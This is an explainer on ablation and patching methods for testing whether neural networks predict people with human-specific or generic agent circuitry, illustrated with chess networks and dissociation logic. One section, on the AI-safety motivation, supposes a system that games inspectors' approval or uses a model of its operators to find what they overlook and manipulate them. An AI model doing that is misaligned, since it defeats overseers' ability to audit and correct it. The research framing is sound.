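# Ablation Tests for Separate Human-Specific and Generic Agent Circuitry in Neural Networks

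## The question and the tools needed to ask it

In an ablation test, researchers switch off part of a neural network and measure which of its abilities get worse. Neurologists have long learned about the brain in a similar way, by studying patients whose injuries took away one ability and left another intact. Researchers can use ablation to test whether a network that predicts behaviour has separate machinery for predicting people, or predicts them with the same machinery it uses for anything that pursues a goal.

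Suppose someone trains a network on chess games, some between people and some between chess engines (programs that choose moves by searching ahead). The network reads the moves so far and gives a probability to every legal next move. Working out the strongest move helps it predict an engine. This also helps it predict a club player, who is trying to win too, but so does knowing that club players overlook bishops on the far side of the board. The network might make these predictions with one set of parts, two separate sets, or a shared set plus something extra for people. We can't tell which from its predictions alone.

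Generic agent circuitry means the parts of a network that help predict any goal-directed agent, human or artificial. Human-specific circuitry means the parts that help predict humans but not artificial agents. An artificial agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a chess engine, a scripted player in a video game or a simulated learner that chases rewards. One network can contain both kinds. For example, a chess network could use a shared calculation of strong moves to predict both humans and engines, and a separate correction to predict human blunders.

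### Three meanings of "human-specific"

The word "human" can refer to the agent's label, the agent's behavior, or the source of the data. An experimenter who doesn't distinguish between these can find a "human" component that has very little to do with people.

Labels alone can have a large effect. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 language models play a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the closest guess to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best guess is about 22, and the reasoning continues down to 0. People usually stop at 22 to 33. Kim changed only the description of the opponents and ran each version 50 times per model. In 21 of the 28 models, the guesses dropped when the opponents were described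 as AI models, with a typical median of 20 against humans and 0 against AI. Some older models ignored the label, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median of 50 whoever the opponents were. Kim interprets the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but the result doesn't seem to require that, since a model could have learned from its training text that programs play such games more rationally than people. The models saw only a label and no human behaviour, so a component that only registers the label could look human-specific in an ablation test.

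The behavioural sense is the more interesting one, because people make characteristic errors, and a network can learn these whether or not anything marks the player as a person. The label and the behaviour also don't always match. When a cheater on a chess website copies moves from an engine, the record shows a human name but an engine's moves. A programmer can also build an engine that blunders the way club players do. Under the definition above, a component that predicts club-player blunders stops being human-specific once the comparison includes such an engine. So a claim of human-specificity always depends on which artificial agents the experimenter compared people with.

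The origin of the data can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Human games may come from a website with fast clocks and popular openings, while engine games come from a tournament with neither. A component that tracks the opening would then matter more for one set than for the other. For language models, labeling data "human" by its origin is nearly useless, because people wrote most of the text the models learned from, including the text about chess engines.

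### A template for any rational agent

The idea of a predictor that works on any goal-directed agent is much older than these networks. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) also began with a chess-playing computer and considered how its opponent might predict its moves. The opponent could in principle trace the physics of the machine, but this is hopeless in practice. Following the program's instructions is little better, since the best programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict that way. The remaining option is to work out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and described it as treating the machine "rather like an intelligent human opponent".

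Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the strategy step by step. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". The strategy works on a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. According to the 1971 paper, it would even work on the inhabitants of a distant planet, because it carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action, not human foibles.

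This is close to a specification for generic agent circuitry, in which a single routine takes goals, information and constraints as inputs and returns an action. The network could make very different predictions for a person and an engine using exactly the same parts, because only the inputs would differ. The downward revision might involve human-specific circuitry if it relies on a list of the particular mistakes that people make, but not if it relies on a single measure of how rational an agent is, which would work for people, weak engines and mice alike.

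Dennett described a strategy for predicting behavior, and his argument does not imply that a neural network must implement it. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020) stress in *Re-imaging the intentional stance* that the strategy fits people and artificial agents equally well. Earlier brain-imaging experiments had obscured this point by comparing a thinking human opponent with a rule-following computer.

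### The template misapplied to people

A template for rational agents should give wrong predictions for agents that are not very rational. Language models tested in 2024 made this kind of error. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, had five models predict which of two gambles a person would pick. One option might be $5 for certain and the other an even chance of $10. The researchers had records of real choices on 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They counted the option with the highest expected value (the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities) as the rational choice.

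When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. More capable models erred further in this direction, with a correlation of 0.57 for Llama-3-8B and 0.80 for the larger Llama-3-70B. People depart from expected value in a patterned way. For example, they take risks for a small chance of a large gain but avoid them when a gain is likely. The models' step-by-step predictions largely missed this pattern.

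In the most suggestive result, reported in an appendix, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a monkey. Its step-by-step predictions became less rational, as expected, but they also fit the human data better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for six human profiles of different ages and sexes. GPT-4o could therefore make less rational predictions that matched people better, but it did so when the chooser was labeled a monkey rather than a human.

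These results do not show that the models contain a fixed rational template. The prompt told them that the chooser had "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an expected-value calculation. The effect also depended on step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, its correlation with the benchmark fell to 0.28. People also make the same error. In a second task, models and people ranked 47 observed choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, and both did so roughly as if the chooser were rational. When the items were candies, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. The models may have learned from text how people expect one another to behave, in which case even a template that appears generic would have a human origin.

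Later work on other tasks supports the same conclusion. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study of ChatGPT and Claude in the Keynesian beauty contest, the family of games that includes Kim's guessing game. The models overestimated how logical their human opponents would be and often lost by playing "too smart". *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined the gambles that models choose for themselves and found that the choices of frontier reasoning models were fairly close to rational. Models may therefore mispredict people because they work out what they would choose themselves and offer that as the prediction. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's own choices also correlated strongly with the benchmark, at about 0.9.

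None of this shows which parts of the network produce these errors. A single routine for all agents would produce them, and so would a separate routine for people that had been learned incorrectly. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model can predict human choices well from correlations and population-level regularities without capturing the preferences or mental shortcuts that produced them. Similarly, a network's predictions don't reveal how it computes them, and finding out requires intervening on its internals.

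### Components, ablation and patching

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. Most language models are transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (such as parts of words or chess moves) and keep a separate list of numbers for each token at every layer. Attention heads carry information between positions in the sequence, so the numbers at the latest move can reflect a bishop move from ten turns earlier. Each neuron works on one position at a time and outputs a single number that rises when some pattern is present. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

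A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many activations. Researchers use directions because networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so removing any single neuron would reveal little.

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the rest of the network keeps running. The experimenter overwrites the component's activation and compares the network's new predictions with the original ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual replacement values as zero, the activation's average over a dataset, and its value on another input.

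The comparison needs a score, and the natural one is prediction loss: the average negative log probability that the network gave to the action the agent actually took. For N actions with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

The loss is measured in nats, meaning that it uses the natural logarithm, and lower is better. A network that gave every actual move a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The loss would be 0.69 if each probability were 0.5, and 2.30 if each were 0.1.

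To test for human-specific circuitry, the experimenter ablates a component and records the rise in loss on human moves, $\Delta L_H$, and on artificial agents' moves, $\Delta L_A$. Suppose the network gives a person's move a probability of 0.40 before the ablation and 0.20 afterwards, and gives an engine's move 0.60 before and 0.58 afterwards. The loss has risen by 0.69 nats for the person's move and by only 0.03 for the engine's. If this pattern held over thousands of moves, the component would be a candidate for human-specific circuitry. A substantial rise in both losses would instead make it a candidate for generic agent circuitry.

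Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, among other names. *PatchLens* (2026), an explainer for non-experts, gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum sentence again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks in this context. If the answer doesn't change,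 the relevant information was somewhere else.

In the chess case, the experimenter could run the model on the same position twice, once with a human label and once with an engine label, and patch activations from the human run into the engine run. If the prediction then shifted towards the typical human move, that would show that the patched component carries the information about who is playing. Ablating the component would instead test whether the model's predictions depend on it.

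Patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes, to approximate the effect of patching each component. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to cover all of them.

### Single and double dissociation

The terms used to interpret such results come from brain research. In a single dissociation, damage to one place impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, damage to a different place also has the reverse effect, impairing the second ability and sparing the first. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955.

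The textbook example comes from the patients of two nineteenth-century physicians, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke. Broca's patients could no longer speak but still understood speech. Wernicke's patients could still produce speech, though it was jumbled, and they could not understand it. Post-mortem examinations showed that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain. The neurology of language is more complicated than either man thought, but the logic of the comparison still holds. With Broca's patients alone, one could object that speaking is the harder task and that any brain injury would affect it first. Wernicke's patients make that objection much harder to sustain.

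For the chess network, a single dissociation would be an ablation that raises the loss on human moves without changing the loss on engine moves. A double dissociation would also need a second ablation, of other components, that raises the loss on engine moves without changing the loss on human moves. How much a double dissociation would prove is a separate question.

### Why anyone wants the test

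The test is of scientific interest because it would help show what a network has learned when it predicts people well. The more pressing reason to run it comes from AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into advanced AI systems that work without modelling humans. Ramana Kumar was then at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

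Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. But a system that has learned what people approve of may produce a design that suits the inspectors' judgement better than it suits the city. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They also worry that if a bug gives a system a faulty objective, the system could use a good psychological model of its operators to work out what they will overlook and how to manipulate them. This would be much harder without such a model.

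Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human models are difficult to avoid. A transit network is for people, so even stating the task of designing one involves them, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. Modelling humans may also be the best way to get good performance on many tasks. People also need to oversee powerful systems, and a system under human oversight has a strong incentive to learn about its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case as decisive, but they conclude that if modelling humans is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. A developer who takes that advice needs some way to check whether a finished system models humans anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, but their essay does not explain how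 to confirm this for a particular system.

An ablation test could help show whether a network keeps its knowledge of people in separate parts or predicts people mostly with generic agent circuitry. If the knowledge is separate, a developer might be able to remove those parts and keep the network's ability to predict other programs. If the circuitry is mostly generic, removing it would also remove much of the network's ability to predict any agent. Training without human data would then be less reassuring too, because a system trained only on artificial agents might already have most of what it needs to predict a person.

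No published study found as of December 2026 runs the whole test. The test requires a single network that predicts both people and artificial agents on the same task. Researchers would ablate the network's components and measure the damage to each kind of prediction separately, with the two prediction tasks matched for difficulty and type of data. Researchers have done parts of this test on other networks and for other purposes, so the evidence on human-specific circuitry is mostly indirect.

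## What each pattern of damage would show

An ablation test is useful only if the experimenter knows beforehand which results would support which hypothesis. A network could combine its circuits for predicting people with its circuits for predicting artificial agents in four main ways, all of which the chess network can illustrate.

The simplest arrangement is one shared circuit, in which every component that helps the network predict people also helps it predict engines, and only the inputs differ. A network could also have a shared core that finds good moves for any player, plus a human-specific part that corrects for human blunders. A third arrangement adds another part to these two, which captures habits peculiar to engines, such as shuffling pieces back and forth in a won position. Lastly, a network could have two complete predictors with no parts in common.

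| Architecture | Can an ablation harm human prediction alone? | Can an ablation harm artificial-agent prediction alone? | Does removing some component harm both? | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared circuit | No | No | Yes | No dissociation |
| Shared core plus a human-specific addition | Yes | No | Yes | Single dissociation |
| Shared core plus an addition for each kind of agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Double dissociation |
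| Two separate circuits | Yes | Yes | No | Double dissociation |

These results assume that the experimenter finds the right components and removes each one completely. Two separate circuits would produce a double dissociation, and so would a shared core with two additions. Only the core distinguishes the two designs, because removing part of it harms both kinds of prediction.

Damage to both tasks is good evidence of generic agent circuitry only if the same ablation spares a task that involves no agent, such as listing the legal moves. Any chess network has to track where the pieces stand, and removing the components that do this would spoil every prediction, even in a network with two otherwise separate predictors.

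### When a single dissociation is all there is to find

Suppose the network has a shared core and a human-specific addition. Removing the addition raises the loss on human moves but not on engine moves. Removing part of the core raises both. Nothing in this network serves engine prediction alone, so no ablation can harm engine prediction without also harming human prediction. The absence of a double dissociation therefore does not rule out human-specific circuitry.

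Memory research has a parallel case, described in *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010). In the model of memory that dominated the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should also impair long-term learning. The patient HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits. The model ruled out the reverse pattern, and Tim Shallice called it "theoretically impossible" when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested it to him. The two then reported it in the patient KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally.

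In the chess network, an ablation that harmed only engine prediction would correspond to the case of KF. It would be evidence against a core with only a human-specific addition, and for either a core with two additions or two separate circuits.

It would also help with the problem that one shared circuit can produce a single dissociation too. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. The same rats could lose half the cortex and keep their habit of running a simpler maze. The complex maze may simply have needed more of the same tissue. Chater and Ganis (1991) compare this kind of result to running and walking. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs.

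If predicting human moves takes more of a shared circuit's capacity than predicting engine moves does, a mild ablation could harm only the human predictions, just as if it had removed a human-specific addition. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact in his 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. His 1991 summary of the book lists two further problems: patients differ from one another before their injuries, and brains reorganise afterwards. Ablation largely avoids these two problems because the experimenter can restore the same network and damage it again somewhere else, but it can still produce a resource artefact.

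Ablation can also miss a human-specific addition. Davies describes networks for reading aloud in which two routes can both learn irregular words such as "pint", so removing one route entirely may not harm the reading of those words. Similarly, a shared core that had learned some common blunders could partly compensate for the loss of a human-specific part.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter ablates two components, $a$ and $b$, one at a time, and measures the rise in prediction loss:

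| Ablated component | Rise in loss on humans (nats) | Rise in loss on artificial agents (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| $b$ | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A rise of 0.30 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the moves actually played falls to about 74 percent of its former value. A rise of 0.25 lowers it to about 78 percent, and rises of 0.02 and 0.03 lower it to about 98 and 97 percent.

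The usual summary of such a table is the interaction, which measures how far the gap between the two tasks depends on the choice of component:

$$I = [\Delta L_H(a) - \Delta L_A(a)] - [\Delta L_H(b) - \Delta L_A(b)].$$

Here $I = (0.30 - 0.02) - (0.03 - 0.25) = 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.50$ nats. The interaction would be zero if the difference in damage between the two tasks were the same for both ablations.

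A large interaction does not rule out a shared circuit. Suppose the network has only one circuit, and the two ablations differ only in how much of it they destroy. Suppose also that the loss on artificial agents rises steadily with damage, while the loss on humans barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A light ablation might raise the loss by 0.03 nats on humans and 0.12 on artificial agents, and a severe one by 0.90 and 0.40. The interaction is $(0.90 - 0.40) - (0.03 - 0.12) = 0.59$, which is larger than before. The light ablation does more harm on artificial agents and the severe one does more harm on humans, so the result looks like a double dissociation. Davies credits Shallice with showing that a single system can produce this pattern in two patients with different amounts of damage.

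The way to catch the error is to compare the two ablations within each task. The severe ablation does more harm than the light one to both tasks (0.90 against 0.03 and 0.40 against 0.12), as one would expect if it simply destroyed more of the same thing. A crossover requires the order to reverse:

$$\Delta L_H(a) > \Delta L_H(b) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta L_A(b) > \Delta L_A(a).$$

The original example passes because component $a$ matters more than $b$ for predicting humans (0.30 versus 0.03), and $b$ matters more than $a$ for predicting artificial agents (0.25 versus 0.02).

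The within-task comparison also avoids comparing a nat of human loss with a nat of engine loss. The two may not represent equal damage, especially if one task was easier for the network before ablation. Stretching or compressing either scale can change the interaction, but the crossover remains as long as the order of scores stays the same.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to test whether damage to language models could separate comprehension from production, but the index of differential damage depended on how the two scores were scaled. Both scores also included the probability of the same target word, which made the two abilities look linked whether or not they were. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the behavioural test. Losses on humans and on artificial agents come from different moves, so they don't share a term, but comparing them still depends on how they are scaled.

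### Why one resource cannot produce the crossover

Suppose both kinds of prediction depend on a single resource, and let $r$ be the amount left after an ablation. The human loss $L_H(r)$ and the artificial-agent loss $L_A(r)$ can be any functions that never increase as $r$ grows. Ablating $a$ leaves $r_a$ and ablating $b$ leaves $r_b$. Both ablations start from the same intact network, so comparing how much they raise a given loss is the same as comparing that loss after each ablation.

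Now suppose the crossover occurs. The loss on humans is higher after ablating $a$, so $L_H(r_a) > L_H(r_b)$. More of the resource never makes the loss worse, so $r_a < r_b$. But the loss on artificial agents is higher after ablating $b$, so $L_A(r_b) > L_A(r_a)$, and the same reasoning gives $r_b < r_a$. These inequalities cannot both be true, so a single resource cannot produce the crossover.

The proof assumes that the resource is a single quantity and that performance on either task does not worsen as that quantity grows. It holds however much harder one task is than the other. Under these assumptions, scores stuck at chance or at their best possible value can hide a crossover but cannot create one, apart from random measurement error.

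The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner examined the second assumption in 1988. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) restate and correct their argument in *Beyond Existence*. A resource might help with one task and hinder the other. For example, a component that pushes every prediction towards the strongest move would improve predictions of engines but worsen predictions of people. Weakening that component in one experiment and strengthening it in another would produce a crossover, even though only one resource was involved.

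Dunn and Kirsner therefore asked for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which scores on the two tasks move in opposite directions between one pair of conditions and in the same direction between another pair. A single resource cannot produce both results if each task's score only rises or only falls as the resource increases. Kadlec and van Rooij point out that the crossover alone is enough if both tasks are known to improve with the resource.

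The worked example contains a reversed association if the intact network counts as a condition. The two scores move in opposite directions between ablation $a$ and ablation $b$, but ablation $a$ makes the network worse than the intact one at predicting both humans and artificial agents. The difference for artificial agents is only 0.02 nats, which could be noise. An ablation that clearly harmed both tasks, perhaps by 0.40 nats on humans and 0.35 on artificial agents, would be stronger evidence of a reversed association.

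Dunn and Kirsner went further and held that a reversed association could occur only when the underlying processes were independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample. Let the efficiency of one process be $p$ and that of a second be $-p^2$, so that the first determines the second. If performance on one task is the sum of the two, $p - p^2$, it rises until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on another task always rises with $p$, the two performances rise together at first and then move in opposite directions. A reversed association can thus come from two processes that always change together. In a neural network, this could happen when one component takes its input from another.

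A setting whose best value depends on the agent would also defeat the proof. Suppose a network stores one number for how rational the current player is, set high for engines and low for club players. Fixing the number at its high value would spoil predictions for club players, and fixing it at its low value would spoil predictions for engines. One generic component would then produce a full crossover, because neither kind of prediction improves steadily as the number grows. Dennett's strategy of assuming rationality and revising downwards could work this way, so the worry is realistic. Adding a weak engine to the comparison would expose the problem, because the ablation that harmed predictions for club players would also harm predictions for the weak engine.

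### Two generic resources can produce it

A crossover is good evidence that the network uses more than one resource, but neither has to be specific to humans. Suppose a chess network has a memory for familiar patterns and a routine for looking ahead. It uses both to predict every player's moves, but relies more on the pattern memory for humans and more on the look-ahead routine for engines. Removing the pattern memory raises the loss by 0.30 nats on humans and 0.10 on engines. Removing the look-ahead routine raises it by 0.10 on humans and 0.25 on engines.

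The crossover condition holds, since 0.30 exceeds 0.10 for humans and 0.25 exceeds 0.10 for engines. The interaction is $0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35$ nats. But both components help predict both kinds of player, so both are generic agent circuitry. The single-resource proof doesn't apply because each ablation leaves more of one resource and less of the other, so the ablations can't be ranked by a single amount.

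Davies describes the same possibility in patients. Two modules both contribute to two tasks, but each task depends more on a different module. Partial damage to either module then lowers performance mainly on the task that depends more on it.

To call a component human-specific, then, an experimenter needs evidence that the network doesn't use it to predict artificial agents. The 0.02 nats in the worked example is much better evidence than the 0.10 here, provided there are enough moves to measure such a small effect precisely. The experimenter should also remove the component completely, because a generic component may have more capacity than the easier task needs, and partial removal would then make it look specific to the harder task.

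A double dissociation can occur even in a system with no sensible division into parts. Shallice gave the example of two people with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other has the opposite problem. No one would conclude that the brain has separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. A chess network might spread its knowledge of players along a continuum, from beginners to grandmasters and on to engines. Ablating different stretches of it would then produce a double dissociation between people and engines, although the network had only organised players by strength.

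### Double dissociations without modules

The best-known example of a double dissociation produced by unequal use of shared parts is in a network that reads words. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) wanted to explain why brain injuries sometimes affect concrete and abstract words differently. The patient PW read 67 percent of concrete words but 13 percent of abstract ones, while the patient CAV read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones.

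Plaut and Shallice trained a network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning and from there to its pronunciation. It learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words in pairs that differed by a single letter, such as "flea" and "plea". Each word's meaning was a set of features drawn from a list of 98, such as "living" or "has duration". Concrete words had an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7. Every word used two pathways. The direct pathway led from letters to meaning, and the clean-up pathway ran in a loop from the meaning units and back, pulling a rough first guess towards a familiar meaning.

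They then removed connections at random, 50 times for each place and amount of damage, and averaged the results:

| Damage | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of connections from letters to the next layer | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70 percent of connections from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The results pass the within-task comparison. Damage to the clean-up pathway harmed concrete words more than abstract words, and damage to the direct pathway had the opposite effect. Concrete words, with their richer meanings, had come to depend more on clean-up. An observer who knew only the scores might have inferred separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although the network had no such modules.

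The crossover depended on the amount of damage. With less than half of the clean-up connections gone, the network read the two kinds of word about equally well. With 40 percent of the letter connections gone, it read only 23.0 percent of concrete words and 10.4 percent of abstract ones, so Plaut and Shallice would have found no crossover if they had compared that damage with the same severe clean-up damage. An experimenter who tries only one strength of ablation could easily miss a crossover.

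Plaut discussed the result further in a 1995 paper, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. It seemed to contradict work by John Bullinaria and Nick Chater, who had concluded that year that damaging a fully distributed network, in which many units share every task, could produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replied that the two sides disagreed mainly about the word "module". The two pathways in Plaut's network contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and one could call them modules or not. For the human-specific question, whether they are called modules matters less than that both pathways served both kinds of word.

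Bullinaria also warned about small networks. With 30 hidden units (the units between input and output), one unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the total from all the units, because the others partly cancelled it out. Removing that unit could flip the answer, and such chance effects can look like double dissociations. These large contributions were rare with 100 hidden units. Anyone testing ablation methods on a toy network therefore has to check that its double dissociations also appear in a larger one.

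Bullinaria produced a crossover in a fully distributed network. The network learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 that did not, and it trained on the exceptions about 30 times as often, which made them easier to retain. Light damage mostly destroyed the regular items, while heavy damage mostly destroyed the exceptions. Bullinaria got opposite dissociations that crossed over by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections at carefully chosen strengths. This required both kinds of damage and a delicate balance between regularity and frequency. It is a reason to ablate $a$ and $b$ by the same method, and to be careful when a network has trained on far more games by people than by engines.

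Chance can also produce double dissociations, particularly when researchers test many components. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network were just the two tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a larger 2006 experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 percent of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on irregular verbs fell to half its original level or lower while performance on regular verbs stayed at 95 percent or better, and only one copy showed the reverse.

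That one copy is enough for a double dissociation, but Davies estimates the probability of getting one from this network at about 1.3 in a million. The estimate is for two damaged copies picked at random, so it doesn't apply when a researcher tests thousands of components and reports the most striking two. Measuring the chosen pair again on new data would guard against noise in the scores, but not against a real accident of how work is spread across the network.

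Davies concludes that a double dissociation is evidence to weigh, and never a proof of separate modules. Chater likewise argues that each case has to stand on its merits, alongside other evidence. Davies sets out the weighing with Bayes' theorem. If $T_2$ is the theory that a system has two routes, $T_1$ the theory that it has one, and $D$ a double dissociation, then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)} .$$

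The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow's counts give the denominator for their network, and Davies suggests estimating the numerator by damaging a network known to have two routes in the same random way. If double dissociations turned out to be much more common in the two-route network, finding one would be evidence for two routes.

The same formula can compare the hypothesis that a network has human-specific circuitry with the hypothesis that it has two generic resources that the tasks use unequally. Both hypotheses make a crossover likely, so a crossover alone would hardly shift the odds between them. The odds would shift much further toward human-specific circuitry if completely removing a component badly harmed the prediction of humans but left the prediction of many different artificial agents unchanged, because removing a generic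 resource would rarely have that effect.

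## Choosing and removing components

A large language model can have millions of neurons, so nobody can ablate every possible set of them and look at the results. An experimenter has to pick likely components first and then test the choice. For the chess network, the procedure would be:

1. Build pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible but have different correct predictions.
2. On half of the games, rank the components by how much they seem to contribute to predicting people, and rank them again for engines.
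3. Ablate the top-ranked components while the network predicts moves in the other half.
4. Record the rise in loss on human moves and on engine moves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random components that match the chosen ones in number, layer and activation size.

The ranking and the ablation use different games because some components will rank highly only by luck on the games used to rank them. Each game should go entirely into one half, since successive positions in a game are almost the same input. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) went further by choosing neurons on one task and ablating them on another. The chess equivalent would be to choose components on fast games and test them on slow ones.

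### Building the pairs

Han and colleagues built prompt pairs for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The two prompts in each pair differ in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, Ali feels joyful after just winning a competition and sad after just losing it. The researchers kept a pair only if the model answered both prompts correctly and the prompts had the same number of tokens, so that every activation had a counterpart at the same position.

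In chess, an experimenter could take a position from a club game and move one enemy knight so that it no longer attacks the player's queen. This changes the player's likely move. The experimenter then ranks components by how much they contribute to the change in the network's prediction, and the highest-ranked are candidates for ablation. Pairs of original and edited positions from engine games give a second ranking. Both rankings will include generic components, such as any that detect attacks, so a high rank on the human pairs shows only that a component helps predict people. Ablating it then shows whether it also helps predict engines.

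Keeping only correct answers is awkward when the task is to predict people, because two club players in the same position often choose different moves and there is no single right answer. Selecting only the human moves that the network predicted well would remove most blunders, which are where human-specific circuitry is most likely to matter. For positions that many people have faced, it would be better to compare the network's probabilities with how often people chose each move.

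### Ranking with a localizer

A localizer is a set of contrasting inputs used to pick out the components that respond to one kind of task. The method comes from brain imaging. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for units involved in theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others) in 20 language models. In one contrast, the target stories are about a person with a false belief, while the control stories are about something like an out-of-date bus timetable. In another, the model reads the same story about a bargaining game twice, once with a question at the end about what a player believes and once with a question about how much money the player will have.

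The researchers recorded every unit's activation at the last token before the answer and compared the two conditions with a t-test. For human and engine games, the statistic for component $i$ would be

$$t_i = \frac{\bar z_{i,H} - \bar z_{i,A}}{\sqrt{s_{i,H}^2/n_H + s_{i,A}^2/n_A}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average activation in a condition, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of inputs. If a neuron averages 0.9 on 100 human positions and 0.6 on 100 engine positions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, then $t = 0.3/0.071 \approx 4.2$. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the significant units, up to a maximum of 1 percent of all units.

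They also tried a stricter version for localizers with several target and control conditions, which computes $t$ for every pairing of a target condition with a control condition and keeps the smallest value. With two groups of human players and two engines, a component would have to distinguish each group from each engine, so one that only reacted to one engine's odd style would fail. To check stability, the researchers ran ten rounds of choosing units on 90 percent of the stimuli and testing them on the remaining 10 percent. The ordinary localizers passed at least eight of the ten rounds, and the strict ones passed five to seven.

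### Ranking with attribution patching

A localizer measures only whether a component's activation differs. Attribution patching also takes into account whether the difference affects the prediction. Han and colleagues multiplied the two:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the task score, such as the log probability of the move actually played, and the last factor is its gradient.

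Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original input and 0.5 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.20. Its attribution is $1.5 \times 0.20 = 0.30$ nats. Another neuron goes from 1.0 to 6.0, but its gradient is only 0.01, so its attribution is 0.05 nats. A localizer could still rank the second neuron higher because its activation changes much more.

The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two activations. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how badly this assumption fails in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so an experimenter who ablated the top 20 by that ranking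 would have missed it.

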